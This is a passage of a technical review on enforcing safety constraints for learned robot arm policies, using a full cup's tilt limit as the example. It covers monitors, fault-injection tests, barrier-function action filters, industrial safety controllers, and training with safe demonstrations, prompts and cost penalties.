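Engineers can look for these gaps before a policy exposes them. *Safety monitors for critical autonomous systems*, from the French research laboratory LAAS-CNRS, describes SMOF, a method that starts with a HAZOP-style risk analysis. In a HAZOP, or hazard and operability study, engineers go through a process step by step and ask what would happen if each action came too early, too late, too strongly or not at all. SMOF then uses formal verification to derive safety rules from the analysis. Starting from hazards makes it easier to notice a danger outside the phase an engineer had in mind.

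Applying the same questions to the cup gives a simple test. The tester records the cup's tilt over the whole run, adds the entry, exit and spill rules, and introduces one fault in each phase. On a physical robot, a small orientation sensor taped to the cup can record the tilt. The tester need not turn the whole-run record into a permanent rule. In a pouring task, for example, a person can review each large tilt and decide whether it was intended.

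In a ten-second simulated run, the fingers close on the cup at 3.0 s, the arm carries it until 7.5 s, and the fingers open at 8.0 s with the cup on the tray. The cup rule is the weak-until formula, using the cup's exact tilt. The whole-run check raises an alarm whenever the tilt exceeds 15°. The table shows when each check should raise its first alarm, worked out by hand from the definitions and rough estimates of how the cup and water move. A dash means no alarm.

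| Injected fault | Cup rule | Whole-run tilt | Entry rule | Exit rule | Spill rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At 2.0 s the forearm bumps the cup, which rocks to 30° and back | – | 2.1 s | – | – | 2.7 s |
| At 3.0 s the gripper takes the cup with the wrist near its limit, and from 6.0 s the arm leans it to 20° at 15° per second | 7.0 s | 7.0 s | 3.0 s | – | – |
| At 5.0 s the arm brakes at 6 m/s² with the cup upright | – | – | – | – | 5.6 s |
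| At 7.5 s the fingers open 10 cm above the tray, and the cup lands upright with a splash | – | – | – | 7.5 s | 8.1 s |
| At 9.0 s the withdrawing hand knocks the cup over | – | 9.1 s | – | – | 9.7 s |

The cup rule detects only the bad grasp, four seconds after the fingers close. SafeManip's slip test would detect none of the five faults, because the cup never moves relative to the gripper while the robot holds it. Peng and colleagues' stopping rule would end the run at about 8.5 s, before the hand knocks the cup over.

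The spill rule catches every fault that spills water, but only after the spill and only if its predicate is sensitive enough. When the cup rocks to 30°, it loses about 15 ml, or 4% of its water. Peng and colleagues' *spilled* predicate requires a loss of more than 15%, about 60 ml here, so it would remain false.

Hard braking triggers only the late alarm from the spill rule, which shows that a rule is missing. The water surface slopes by about 31° under that braking, so a limit on effective tilt would catch the fault as it happens. After adding this limit, the tester should repeat all five faults and a normal run. The normal run should trigger no alarms, since a check that fires constantly would also appear to catch every fault.

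The tests also need to vary the size and timing of each fault. A bump that rocks the cup to 10° should trigger nothing, while one that rocks it to 16° should trigger the whole-run check even if no water spills. A drop during a brief gap in finger contact could fail to trigger the exit rule, even though the drop listed in the table triggers it. These tests provide runs that are known to be unsafe whether or not the monitor flags them, which Huang and colleagues' audit largely lacked. They do not measure how often a policy will produce each fault.

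The easiest way to run the test is to change the tilt values or the contact signal in a recording and run the monitor again. This tests the formula but assumes the predicates are correct. Injecting the fault into the simulator tests the predicates as well, but with a learned policy the rest of the run may then change. Peng and colleagues started two simulated runs from an identical state with the same random seed, and 39% of the pixels in the first overview image differed because of how the simulator renders scenes. The two runs also had different lengths.

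To compare a faulty run with a normal one, a tester should therefore replay a fixed sequence of motor commands and change only the fault. Tests with the policy in control need many repetitions, but they are still useful because the policy may respond to a bump by grasping the cup differently.

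## Enforcing the constraint while the robot moves

A monitor can report that the cup has tilted too far, but the water may already have spilled by then. An action filter sits between the policy and the motors and changes a command before the arm carries it out. The filter leaves the policy's network unchanged, so an engineer can tighten the limit by editing one number.

If a limit applies throughout a task, the robot starts within it and the filter only has to keep the robot there. A phase-dependent limit may take effect when the robot is already outside it.

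### A barrier function for tilt

Many filters use a control barrier function, written h, which is positive where the state is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. For the cup, a suitable choice is

h = cos(tilt) − cos(15°)

cos(tilt) equals u_z, the vertical component of the cup's upright axis **u**, so h = u_z − 0.966. h is 0.034 for an upright cup, 0.019 at 10° of tilt, and −0.100 at 30°.

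Forbidding negative values of h is not enough, because an arm that reaches the limit at full speed cannot stop there. The filter therefore also restricts how fast h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −γh

The engineer chooses the gain γ, a positive number in units of "per second". As the cup nears the limit, h shrinks, and so does the rate at which h is allowed to decrease. At the limit, h is not allowed to decrease at all. If the condition holds at every moment, h shrinks no faster than e^(−γt), so if it starts above zero, it never reaches zero.

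The next step is to express this condition in terms of the cup's rotation. If the cup turns with angular velocity **ω**, its axis changes at the rate **ω** × **u**. With **z** pointing straight up,

dh/dt = **z** · (**ω** × **u**) = **ω** · (**u** × **z**) = u_y ω_x − u_x ω_y

The vertical component ω_z does not appear, so the filter does not restrict turning about the vertical. The only rotation that matters is the part that changes the tilt, for which dh/dt = −sin(tilt) × (rate of change of tilt). Putting this into the condition gives

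rate of change of tilt ≤ γ × (cos(tilt) − cos 15°) / sin(tilt)

At 10° of tilt with a gain of 5 per second, the right-hand side is 5 × 0.0189 / 0.1736 = 0.54 radians per second, or about 31° per second. The table gives the bound at other angles.

| Tilt | Upper bound on the rate of change of tilt |
|---|---|
| 5° | 99° per second |
| 10° | 31° per second |
| 14° | 5° per second |
| 15° | 0° per second |
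| 20° | −22° per second |
| 30° | −57° per second |

The policy commands joints, so the filter needs the matrix J(q), which converts the joint speeds q̇ into the gripper's angular velocity when the joints are at angles q. At every control step, it solves a quadratic program, an optimisation problem with a squared cost and linear constraints:

minimise ‖q̇ − q̇_policy‖²

subject to (**u** × **z**) · J(q) q̇ ≥ −γh, and to the limits on joint speed

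If the policy's command already satisfies the constraints, the filter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, the filter makes the smallest change to the joint speeds that satisfies them. Suppose the cup is at 10° and the policy's command would tilt it further at 60° per second. The filter reduces this to 31° per second. If the policy keeps commanding a tilt in the same direction, the cup reaches 14.7° after half a second and then slowly approaches 15°.

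Other filters leave the policy's command unchanged until danger is imminent, then replace it with an action from a backup policy. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) notes that this switch can cause sudden, undesirable interventions, and contrasts it with filters that choose the safe action nearest to the one the policy chose. The nearest safe action is usually better when the robot is carrying a full cup, because a sudden change of motion can spill the water even if the cup stays upright.

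The derivation assumes that the cup doesn't move in the gripper, that the arm reaches the commanded speeds at once, and that the filter corrects them continuously. The last assumption matters most near upright, where the bound is very loose. At 20 steps per second, a wrist turning at 300° per second would tilt an upright cup by 15° in one step. The filter therefore has to run more than 20 times per second or cap the wrist's speed. Because a VLA policy produces its actions in batches, the filter also has to check each action just before the arm executes it, using the cup's current tilt.

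### When the limit is already broken

Beyond 15° the bound is negative, so the filter no longer just slows the tilt but requires the robot to reduce it. At 30° with the same gain,

5 × (cos 30° − cos 15°) / sin 30° = −1.0 radian per second

or about 57° per second back towards upright. The filter was off during the approach, so nothing prevented the robot from starting the hold at that angle.

With 8 cm of water in it, the example cup would already have spilled at 30°. With 7 cm it spills at 36.9°, so it could be leaning against a plate at 30° without having spilled when the fingers close on it. The filter then commands a jump from rest to 1 radian per second. If the water is 15 cm from the axis of rotation, reaching the required 0.15 m/s in one 0.05 s step takes an acceleration of 3 m/s², which slopes the water's surface by about 17°. In the worst direction, the effective tilt would be 47°,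 which is above the 36.9° limit, so the correction would cause a spill.

Even without sloshing, the tilt takes 0.27 s to fall from 30° to 20° and 0.61 s to fall from 30° to 16°. It never quite reaches 15°, because h approaches zero as gradually from below as it does from above. To get the cup below 15°, the engineer has to set the filter's limit slightly lower. With a limit of 14°, the tilt falls from 30° to 15° in 0.63 s.

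A lower gain makes the correction gentler but also restricts normal carrying. With a gain of 1, the filter requires the tilt to shrink by only 11° per second at 30°, but at 10° it allows the tilt to grow by only 6° per second. An engineer can avoid this compromise by using one gain for positive h and another for negative h. The engineer must also provide a fallback in case the arm cannot turn as fast as the filter requires, since the quadratic program then has no solution.

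The problem can also arise when the cup is upright. Suppose the filter measures the gripper's tilt, and the gripper is pitched down by 30° when it grasps the cup. To bring the gripper within 15° of level, the filter has to tilt the cup by at least 15°. If the gripper then becomes fully level, the cup leans by 30° and spills. Recording the cup's orientation relative to the gripper at the grasp, as described earlier, prevents this error.

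### Restricting the approach

The most direct fix is to apply the limit before the grasp. At an approach speed of 10 cm/s, the gripper travels about 6 cm in the 0.63 s that the correction takes. Huang and colleagues' software detects an approach at 5 cm from the cup, so starting the limit there would be slightly too late for a gripper pitched at 30°.

A limit that depends on the distance d between gripper and cup leaves more room to get past a bottle than a fixed one. For example,

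permitted tilt = 15° + 3° × (d in centimetres)

allows 45° at 10 cm, 30° at 5 cm and 15° at contact. The barrier function becomes h = cos(tilt) − cos(permitted tilt). Since h now depends on distance as well as tilt, the filter can satisfy the condition in two ways. On an approach at 10 cm/s, a gripper at the limit has to level out at 30° per second. If there is no room to turn, the filter can slow the approach instead, and if the gripper stops, it doesn't have to turn at all.

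This limit applies to the gripper, so it suits a robot that must hold the cup with a level gripper. It cannot help if the cup is already leaning when the robot arrives.

### Choosing the grasp in advance

An approach limit doesn't prevent the robot from grasping the cup with a wrist joint near the end of its range. The cup is level at the grasp, but the joint's position later forces the arm to tilt it. A filter that checks only the next step cannot detect this problem.

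*Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (Sharpless et al., 2026) describes a filter with a longer lookahead. For each action, Q is the largest margin by which any later sequence of actions could still satisfy a temporal logic formula, given everything that has happened so far. If Q is at least zero, the filter allows the action. Otherwise, it substitutes the action with the highest Q. For G(*held* → *level*), such a filter could act before the phase begins, because closing the fingers at a bad angle would make a violation unavoidable.

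However, preventing a violation does not make the robot complete the task. The filter could satisfy the cup formula by keeping the gripper open forever. In a simple example of this kind of delay from So and colleagues, the goal can always be reached one step later, so an action that postpones it always looks as good as one that reaches it. Their filter guarantees that the robot satisfies the formula if the formula contains no "until" operator, or if every "until" has a deadline. ("Eventually" counts as an "until" here.) A team could therefore add a deadline for placing the cup on the tray, and the filter would have to intervene while the robot still had time to try another approach.

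The experiments used two agents in a grid world and a small drone modelled as moving between grid cells. The grid-world agents deadlocked when the filter enforced only the safety part of the formula, but completed the task when it enforced the whole formula. A seven-joint arm with a cup has far too many possible states for an exact table of Q values, so it would need a learned approximation, and the guarantee would then depend on how accurate that approximation is.

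A robot could also choose between the grasps that the policy itself proposes. Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*, use the term "safe dead end" for an action that passes a local safety check but leaves the policy no chance of completing the task safely. In its simplest form, their ideal score is

score(a) = log(probability that the policy picks a) + log(probability of safe completion after a)

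Suppose a policy proposes a pitched grasp with probability 0.8 and a level one with probability 0.2, and would deliver the cup safely after 10% of pitched grasps and 90% of level ones. Multiplying each grasp's probability by its safe-delivery rate gives 0.08 for the pitched grasp and 0.18 for the level one, so the level grasp scores higher. The safe-delivery rates depend on what this policy would do next, and another controller might be able to recover from the pitched grasp.

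Computing that probability exactly is impractical while the robot is moving, so Nguyen and colleagues approximate it for a few candidate actions, and only when an alarm indicates that the policy's choice should be rechecked. Across six simulated settings, this reduced the average safety cost by between 1.9% and 57.5%, and the success rate stayed within 2.5 percentage points of the original policy's. That wide range suggests that the benefit depends heavily on the task. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the alarm is also a weak point, because the program never considers the alternatives if the alarm misses a dead end. For the cup, a team could avoid this problem by always comparing grasps before the fingers close.

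### Tightening the limit gradually, or refusing the lift

If the robot already holds the cup at a bad angle, the filter can start with a wide limit and narrow it. This requires a time-varying barrier function:

h(t) = cos(tilt) − cos(limit(t))

Suppose the limit starts at 30° when the hold begins and falls by 10° per second until it reaches 15°. The moving limit adds a term to dh/dt, so when the tilt is at the limit, the condition requires the tilt to fall at least as fast as the limit does. The robot therefore corrects the tilt at 10° per second for 1.5 s, instead of immediately at 57° per second.

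This method assumes that the tilt is within the limit at the start, that the arm can follow the limit as it narrows, and that the program has the hold's start time. It also allows the tilt to exceed 15° for a while. If the cup holds 7 cm of water and leans 30°, an acceleration of about 1.2 m/s² is enough to spill the water, so the arm has to move gently until it has straightened the cup.

A switched barrier function instead uses a separate h for each phase, for example no limit while the gripper is empty and the 15° limit while it holds the cup. The ordinary derivation applies within each phase. For the guarantee to hold across a switch, the engineer also has to show that the robot always ends one phase in a state that is safe for the next. Frequent switching can also undermine the guarantee. If *held* drops out for 0.1 s while the wrist is turning at 60° per second, the tilt can grow from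 12° to 18°, which already breaks the rule when *held* returns.

The last option is for the filter to block upward motion while the table still supports the cup, until the cup's tilt is within the limit and a level route to the tray exists. If the grasp is bad, the gripper opens and tries again. This prevents a spill during the carry, but the policy may keep commanding the blocked lift. Its training data may not include this situation, so the robot needs a separate routine for releasing the cup and backing away.

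For a nearly full cup, remedies that act before the grasp are most useful, because the water has already spilled by the time the cup is at 30°. Gradual tightening suits a half-full cup or a rule about a less fragile load, such as dry objects on a plate. Refusing the lift is a sensible backup in either case, because it doesn't depend on a good approach.

### A filter that selects rules for the held object

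Brunke and colleagues built the most complete filter of this kind for a robot arm. It enforces three types of rule. Spatial rules keep the gripper out of certain regions, such as the space above a laptop when the gripper is holding a cup of water. Behavioural rules limit how fast the gripper may approach those regions, and pose rules restrict its rotation.

Before the arm moves, the system builds a three-dimensional map from 50 to 200 colour and depth images and labels each object in it. The system then gives GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, a description of the scene, the names of the held object and one other object, and a few worked examples. GPT-4o classifies a given spatial relationship between the two objects as safe or unsafe. The system repeats the query several times and takes the majority answer. Separate queries determine whether the robot may rotate the held object and whether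 it should take extra care near each of the other objects.

The team tested this procedure on more than 50 constraints with known answers. When GPT-4o produced all the constraints in one reply, it found 78% of the correct ones, and 29% of its proposals were correct. With a separate query for each constraint, it found 99%, and 60% of its proposals were correct. Missing a rule is the more dangerous error, so the second method is much better for safety, but the other 40% of its proposals restrict the robot's movement unnecessarily. The researchers adjusted the final prompt until it performed well enough on their validation data, so the figures may be optimistic for unfamiliar objects.

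For each spatial rule, the software fits a smooth closed surface around the forbidden region. To forbid the space above a laptop, it stretches the laptop's shape upward beyond the arm's reach. The barrier function is positive outside this surface. A quadratic program like the one above finds the nearest permitted joint speeds 45 times a second. The program also prevents collisions and keeps the joints within their limits.

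The filter treats rotation differently. Brunke and colleagues first write the pose rule as a strict limit, but then replace it with a penalty in the cost so that the quadratic program is less likely to have no solution. The penalty grows with the predicted rotation away from the orientation at pick-up and with the speed of rotation. In a simplified version with one joint, it acts like a spring, and if the policy keeps commanding the same turning speed, the gripper settles at

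final angle = commanded speed / (w × Δt)

where w is the weight on the angle and Δt is the length of a control step. If an engineer sets w × Δt to 4 per second, a command of 60° per second settles at 15° and a command of 120° per second settles at 30°. A stronger command therefore produces a larger tilt, and no angle acts as a firm limit.

In the main experiment, people steered the arm by remote control in three scenes. The team recorded five runs for each of eight combinations of scene and held object, or 40 runs per method. For five of those combinations, the table shows the average share of time steps that broke a rule.

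| Scene and held object | No filter | Filter for collisions and joint limits only | Full filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books, cup of water | 70.4% | 65.0% | 0% |
| Laptop and books, cup of water | 59.4% | 41.9% | 0% |
| Laptop and books, lit candle | 65.2% | 51.3% | 0% |
| Balloons and paper towel, lit candle | 50.3% | 49.9% | 0% |
| Balloons and paper towel, knife | 49.1% | 30.9% | 0% |

The full filter also had no violations in the other three combinations. These results are strong evidence that it enforces the spatial rules it receives. They do not cover tilt, because the violation count includes the regions, collisions and joint limits but not the rotation penalty. The separate evidence for the pose rule is the 75% reduction in turning speed, which does not show how far the cup leaned.

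The researchers also attached the filter to learned diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually refining random noise, in a real kitchen. They trained the policies for five transport tasks, with five trials each. The filter prevented actions such as putting a metal cup in a microwave or a pressurised spray can on a stove. In a user study on moving a bottle, people completed 132 runs per hour with the filter and 120 without it, and the share of time spent breaking a rule fell from 5% to zero with the filter. The filter did not slow these users down, though moving a bottle is a fairly simple task.

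The design avoids the switching-on problem for the pose rule, which measures rotation from the orientation at pick-up, so the error is always zero when the rule starts. The spatial rules can already be violated when they start. If the robot picks up a cup of water that someone left on a book, the gripper may already be in the forbidden space above the book. In one demonstration, the team lets h fall at a rate of up to h², which works while h is positive. When h is negative, the same limit would let the gripper move deeper into the forbidden region, so a phase-dependent filter needs a function that changes sign with h.

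### Other filters for learned policies

Tölle, Gruner and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases*, place a layer called ATACOM after the policy. Instead of solving an optimisation problem, it transforms the space of actions. For each constraint it adds an extra variable that records how much room is left, which turns the inequality into an equation. The states that satisfy all the equations form a surface, the constraint manifold, and the layer converts the policy's action into motion along that surface:

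safe action = drift compensation + error correction + B(s) × policy action

The matrix B(s) depends on the current state s and removes motion that would leave the surface. The drift term compensates for changes that happen without any action from the robot. The error correction is zero unless the robot has broken a constraint, in which case it pushes the robot back.

The layer needs a model of the robot's motion and a smooth formula for each constraint. The cup's tilt limit could be written as such a formula, but the researchers tested only limits on the workspace, collisions and joint angles. They fine-tuned π0 on 300 demonstrations of picking up fruit and balls, and ran the layer at 60 steps per second and the policy at 15. Every run with the layer stayed within the constraints, whereas π0 alone often hit the table or knocked over obstacles. The average completion time rose only from 23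 to 25 seconds. In the easiest task, the layer also raised the success rate, because keeping the gripper off the table improved its alignment with the fruit.

Tabbara and colleagues replace the hand-written barrier function with a neural network that receives the camera images and a sentence such as "avoid the milk box". For each action, the network predicts how close the robot will later come to breaking the rule, even if it acts as safely as it can after that action. If the predicted margin is too small, the filter samples other actions and picks the safe one closest to the policy's action.

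In their block-stacking task, the rule changes at each stage, when a sentence specifies which block to grasp next. The underlying controller always heads for the nearest block, which is the wrong one at the start of each run. Without the filter, the robot never grasped the blocks in the right order. With the filter and camera input, it did so in 80% of runs with three blocks and 64% with four. It completed the stack in 52% of three-block runs but in none of the four-block runs, partly because the underlying controller was weak and the arm collided with blocks it had already stacked.

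The filter was less successful at avoiding objects. In a task where the robot grasped a block and moved it to a goal, the filter reduced collisions from 76% of runs to 46%, but the success rate fell from 100% to 40%. That would be far too unreliable as the only protection for a full cup. The network also uses only the current sentence, so a tilt rule that appears at the moment of the grasp can't make the filter avoid a bad grasp beforehand.

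A third approach changes how the policy picks its action. *SafeDec* (Kapoor, Ganlath and colleagues, 2025) applies this to navigation policies that choose from a short list of moves, such as stepping forward or turning. For each move, the program predicts the robot's next position and checks the whole path so far against a formula in signal temporal logic. Hard constrained decoding gives zero probability to any move that would break the formula. A softer version makes moves with a larger safety margin more likely but does not exclude any.

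One of their formulas, an ordering rule like "no transport before the lid is on", requires the robot to stay out of one region until it has visited another. Each cell in the table covers 200 runs and shows the share that satisfied this rule, followed by the share that completed the task.

| Method | SPOC | Flare | PoliFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 76% / 80% | 72% / 80.5% | 71% / 81.5% |
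| Switch to a default move such as turning in place | 100% / 69% | 100% / 70% | 100% / 67.5% |
| Hard constrained decoding | 100% / 70.5% | 100% / 73% | 100% / 72.5% |
| Soft version | 91% / 75% | 89% / 79.5% | 95% / 78% |

Hard decoding completed slightly more tasks than the simple fallback because it can use the policy's second choice. The soft version recovered most of the lost task success but broke the rule in 5% to 11% of runs. *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models* (2026) also works with action probabilities and derives a formula for the smallest change that achieves a chosen level of constraint satisfaction.

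Hard decoding is difficult to transfer to an arm. A policy such as π0 outputs continuous joint commands, so there is no list of moves to check. Some VLA policies pick from lists, but they choose each component of the action separately. The cup's tilt depends on all the joints, so one component is not enough to determine whether the complete action is safe.

The filters also differ in how they handle a rule that changes during a task. None of these experiments tested the cup rule, so the last column is based partly on the filters' definitions.

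| Filter | How the rule can change during a task | What happens if the rule is already broken |
|---|---|---|
| Brunke and colleagues | a different held object brings different rules | the rotation rule always starts unbroken, but spatial rules may not |
| Tölle and colleagues | an engineer could add or remove constraints, but the tests used fixed sets | the error correction pushes the robot back |
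| Tabbara and colleagues | a new sentence replaces the old one | the filter looks for the nearest action with a safe prediction, without a guarantee |
| Kapoor and colleagues, hard version | the formula takes account of earlier events | every move counts as a violation, so none is left to choose |
| So and colleagues | the formula takes account of earlier events | the filter tries to act before this happens |

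For the cup, a sensible design would combine an explicit barrier function for the tilt with a check on the grasp before the fingers close. The tilt limit is easy to write down, so a learned network adds uncertainty without much benefit. Predicting which grasps will let the robot carry the cup level is harder, so a learned model is more useful for the grasp check.

### Safety-rated limits in industrial controllers

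Some industrial arms already limit tool orientation with a safety controller that runs separately from the robot's program. On Universal Robots arms, an engineer can define a cone whose direction is fixed relative to the robot's base, and the safety controller stops the arm if the tool's axis leaves the cone. ABB's SafeMove option has a comparable function. For the cup, the engineer would have to choose, as the tool's axis, the gripper axis that is vertical while the gripper holds the cup.

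On Universal Robots' arms, the cone can apply in normal mode, reduced mode or both, so it can serve as a phase-dependent limit. The arm enters reduced mode when a safety input switches off or when the tool crosses a plane the engineer defined in the workspace. The safety input has two redundant channels and typically comes from a guard-door switch, a light curtain or a safety-rated logic controller.

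These limits have the same problem when they switch on. After the change to reduced mode, the arm has half a second to comply with the new limits. Slowing down does not correct a tilted gripper, and if the tool is still outside the cone when the time runs out, the controller stops the arm. An emergency stop may spill water from a full cup, so the gripper needs to be level before the switch. The exact behaviour depends on the controller and its software version, so an engineer should check the manual.

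The main advantage of these functions is that the signals that control them are reliable. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, requires safety functions to meet specified levels of reliability. A common level for robot arms, performance level d, corresponds to less than one dangerous failure per million hours. If a learned phase detector missed one grasp in a thousand on a robot that carries 60 cups an hour, it would leave the limit off about once every 17 hours. The comparison is rough, because the performance level covers faults in the safety system and not whether the engineer chose the right limit. But the gap is too large for a learned detector simply to replace a safety input.

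The gripper's position can sometimes replace the detector. If the robot always picks up cups on one side of a plane and carries them on the other, the controller can switch on the orientation limit when the gripper crosses the plane. It computes the crossing from the arm's joint sensors, without detecting whether the gripper holds anything, but this means an empty gripper also has to stay level beyond the plane.

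Where the phases overlap in space, the orientation limit can be on by default. A learned detector may switch it on earlier, but only a safety-rated signal, such as two independent gripper sensors both detecting open fingers, may switch it off. If the detector makes a mistake, the robot loses some freedom of movement, but the limit stays on while the cup is in the gripper.

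## Training the policy to respect the constraint

An action filter has to correct the same mistake every time the policy makes it. Training can make the mistake rarer, so the filter interrupts the task less often. Engineers can train the policy only on safe examples, add the rule to its instructions, or penalize violations while it learns by trial and error. Penalties discourage violations most directly, but if they apply only while the gripper holds the cup, the robot can also learn to avoid holding the cup.

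### Learning from safe demonstrations

Peng and colleagues built a training set in which every demonstration has passed the monitor that later scores the policies. For each task family, an engineer specifies a short sequence of motions, and a motion planner fills in the details in simulation, using a library of 1,547 hand-marked grasps on 221 objects. The program varies the grasp, the approach and the lift height, and discards any run that fails the task or breaks a rule. The released set has 40 runs for each of the 200 tasks, or 8,000 in total.

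The researchers fine-tuned four policies to reproduce the recorded actions, training a separate copy of each policy for each task family. The table shows the results before and after fine-tuning. GR00T N1.6 has no "before" figures because its released version cannot control this arm.

| Policy | Safe and successful runs | Engaged runs with a violation | All runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
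| π0.5 | 0.3% → 29.8% | 54.0% → 20.9% | 22.3% → 17.5% |
| π0 | 0.2% → 27.0% | 29.6% → 24.8% | 16.7% → 23.8% |
| GR00T N1.6 | – → 15.5% | – → 32.2% | – → 28.0% |
| SmolVLA | 0% → 7.5% | 51.2% → 42.1% | 16.8% → 37.3% |

SmolVLA followed the same pattern as π0. It broke rules in a smaller share of its engaged runs, but it touched objects so much more often that the number of runs with a violation more than doubled. Fine-tuning a weak policy on safe demonstrations can therefore lead to more violations.

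The Lid tasks show how well the policies learned a rule about order. All 1,200 Lid demonstrations keep the container on the table until the lid is on. The next table shows how many Lid runs succeeded after fine-tuning, out of 450 per policy, in both the original and altered versions of the tasks.

| Policy | Successful Lid runs | Of these, runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 56 | 6 (11%) |
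| π0 | 57 | 36 (63%) |
| SmolVLA | 21 | 18 (86%) |
| GR00T N1.6 | 37 | 36 (97%) |

π0 and π0.5 succeeded equally often, but π0 broke the rule in six times as many of its successful runs. Both learned from the same demonstrations, so the difference must come from the policies or their training settings. Imitation also gives the order no special weight. The decision to lift takes up a few steps of a recording that can last more than 1,200, and a mismatch there counts no more than a mismatch anywhere else.

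Unsafe demonstrations probably explain only a small part of the rule violations by learned policies. The policies tested by Huang and colleagues broke rules nine times as often as the human demonstrations did. If they had only copied the demonstrators' mistakes, the two rates would have been about the same. Filtering the demonstrations can remove those mistakes, but it does not stop a policy from drifting into situations that no demonstration covers.

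Huang and colleagues did not use their monitors to train the three versions of GR00T N1.5 mentioned earlier. The first version learned from a broad collection of kitchen tasks, the second from demonstrations of the 50 test tasks, and the third from both in turn. The success rate rose from 17.8% for the first version to 54.7% for the third. Total violations and triggered events both fell by 26%, so the number of violations per triggered event barely changed. The third version met fewer risky situations, mainly because it had fewer collisions, but on average it handled them no more safely.

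That average combines more stable grasps with more frequent violations of the container rule, which is discouraging for a robot that carries water. The rule triggered rarely, so its rates are less precise.

### Why more demonstrations did not help with cabinets

Peng and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on different numbers of demonstrations per task to test whether more data would close the remaining gap. They ran 165 Clutter tests and 105 Cabinet tests for each number of demonstrations.

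| Demonstrations per task | Clutter: safe and successful runs | Cabinet: safe and successful runs | Cabinet: engaged runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 72.6% |
| 8 | 105 | 1 | 34.9% |
| 20 | 111 | 4 | 32.4% |
| 32 | 129 | 1 | 41.9% |
| 40 | 132 | 0 | 29.9% |

In Clutter, where no run broke a rule, more data helped the robot finish. In Cabinet, the first eight demonstrations produced most of the safety gain, and further data made no clear difference. The researchers trained only one model for each number of demonstrations, so the rise to 41.9% may be due to chance.

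Peng and colleagues suggest that the Cabinet policies need different recordings, such as near-failures, recoveries and alternative safe approaches, which are rare in the planner's clean successes. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it. The tasks may also be too hard for this policy, since the robot has to clear an obstacle, open a drawer, put an object inside and close the drawer. Even ignoring safety, the policy never completed more than 7% of the runs.

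For the cup, an engineer can easily collect the missing recordings. The filter keeps a run in which the cup leans to 12° and straightens, but discards one in which it leans to 20° and straightens, even though the policy may need that correction later. Starting the recording at the point of greatest tilt lets the policy learn the correction without learning the mistake.

The filter should also apply the rule only during the carry. If it requires a level gripper throughout the task, it will discard every run in which the arm pitches the gripper down to clear a bottle. The policy would then learn from the remaining data to keep the gripper level all the time.

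### Stating the rule in the instruction

To test whether a rule in the instruction changes behaviour, Peng and colleagues fine-tuned three versions of each of three policies on the same demonstrations. The instructions for the first version contained no safety rule, those for the second ended with the rule in plain English, and those for the third ended with the rule as an LTLf formula. For the Jar tasks, the English text begins "The jar must stay on the table until its hinge is closed". They tested each version with the instruction format it was trained on. The table shows the share of engaged runs without a violation.

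| Task family and policy | No rule | Plain language | LTLf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jar, π0.5 | 61.0% | 73.5% | 69.2% |
| Jar, GR00T N1.6 | 51.4% | 64.0% | 56.6% |
| Jar, SmolVLA | 30.3% | 41.6% | 33.3% |
| Stack, π0.5 | 69.7% | 61.5% | 62.7% |
| Stack, GR00T N1.6 | 38.3% | 31.3% | 40.5% |
| Stack, SmolVLA | 22.2% | 24.6% | 19.2% |

On Jar, plain language helped all three policies, by 11 to 13 percentage points. Each figure comes from only 59 to 78 engaged runs, so chance could explain any one gain, but it is less likely to explain three of similar size. On Stack, where the robot has to take apart a pile of objects without toppling any, neither format helped consistently.

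The Jar policies that broke rules in fewer runs did not complete more tasks safely. With the plain-language rule, π0.5 broke a rule in 20 of 78 runs instead of 30, but its safe and successful runs fell from 21 to 19. With the formula, its safe and successful runs fell to 11. The other two policies never completed a Jar task safely in any format. The drop in violations therefore came from an increase in runs where the robot neither finished the task nor broke a rule.

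The experiment also cannot show whether the policies respond to the meaning of the rule. Every Jar task has the same rule, so the network was never trained on the same scene with a different rule and could treat the extra text as a fixed label. A stronger test for the cup would train a policy on instructions with 10° and 20° limits, each paired with suitable demonstrations, then check whether an instruction with a 15° limit produces a tilt in between.

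Huang and colleagues tested two safety prompts on a version of GR00T N1.5 that had not been trained with them. The short prompt tells the robot to move slowly and put safety above success. The long one adds eight groups of constraints, including an instruction to regrasp any object that slips or tilts.

| Prompt | Successful runs | Runs with at least one violation |
|---|---|---|
| Task instruction only | 43.9% | 71.8% |
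| Short safety prompt | 26.4% | 69.4% |
| Long safety prompt | 6.9% | 65.1% |

The long prompt reduced successful runs by 84% but unsafe runs by only 9%. Even that 9% drop may not reflect safer handling, because a robot that does less has fewer chances to break a rule. Huang and colleagues call the test exploratory and suggest that the effect depends on how the prompt fits the policy's training data. On this evidence, adding a sentence about tilt to a finished policy's instructions is a poor way to keep a cup of water from spilling.

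### Charging a cost for violations

In reinforcement learning, a policy tries actions, usually in a simulator, and training makes the actions that earn more reward more likely. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a cost and a limit on its average. For the cup, a natural choice is

cost(t) = 1 if *held* is true and *level* is false at step t, and 0 otherwise

maximise E[total reward] subject to E[total cost] ≤ b

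Here E is the average over runs and b is the limit. At 20 steps per second, b = 2 allows the gripper to hold the cup past 15° for an average of 0.1 s per run. Because the limit applies to an average, it permits rare but severe violations. A policy that keeps the cup within 15° in 99 runs and holds it sideways for ten seconds in the hundredth has an average cost of 2, which meets the limit.

Training usually combines both aims in one score:

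score = E[total reward] − λ × (E[total cost] − b)

The multiplier λ is at least zero. It grows while the average cost is above the limit and shrinks while the cost is below it. This is called the Lagrangian method, and with it the engineer doesn't have to guess the right penalty in advance.

*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) applied this method to VLA policies for a simulated mobile robot with an arm. The robot has to find an object, pick one up, or do both, in homes drawn from 150,000 generated scenes. Training assigns a cost of 1 to every step that breaks a rule about the current state. When a sequence of events breaks a rule, training assigns a cost of 1 at the end of the sequence. The table compares the result with FLaRe, a policy fine-tuned by reinforcement learning for task success alone.

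| Task | Success: FLaRe | Success: with cost limit | Average cost: FLaRe | Average cost: with cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2% | 86.5% | 12.4 | 1.9 |
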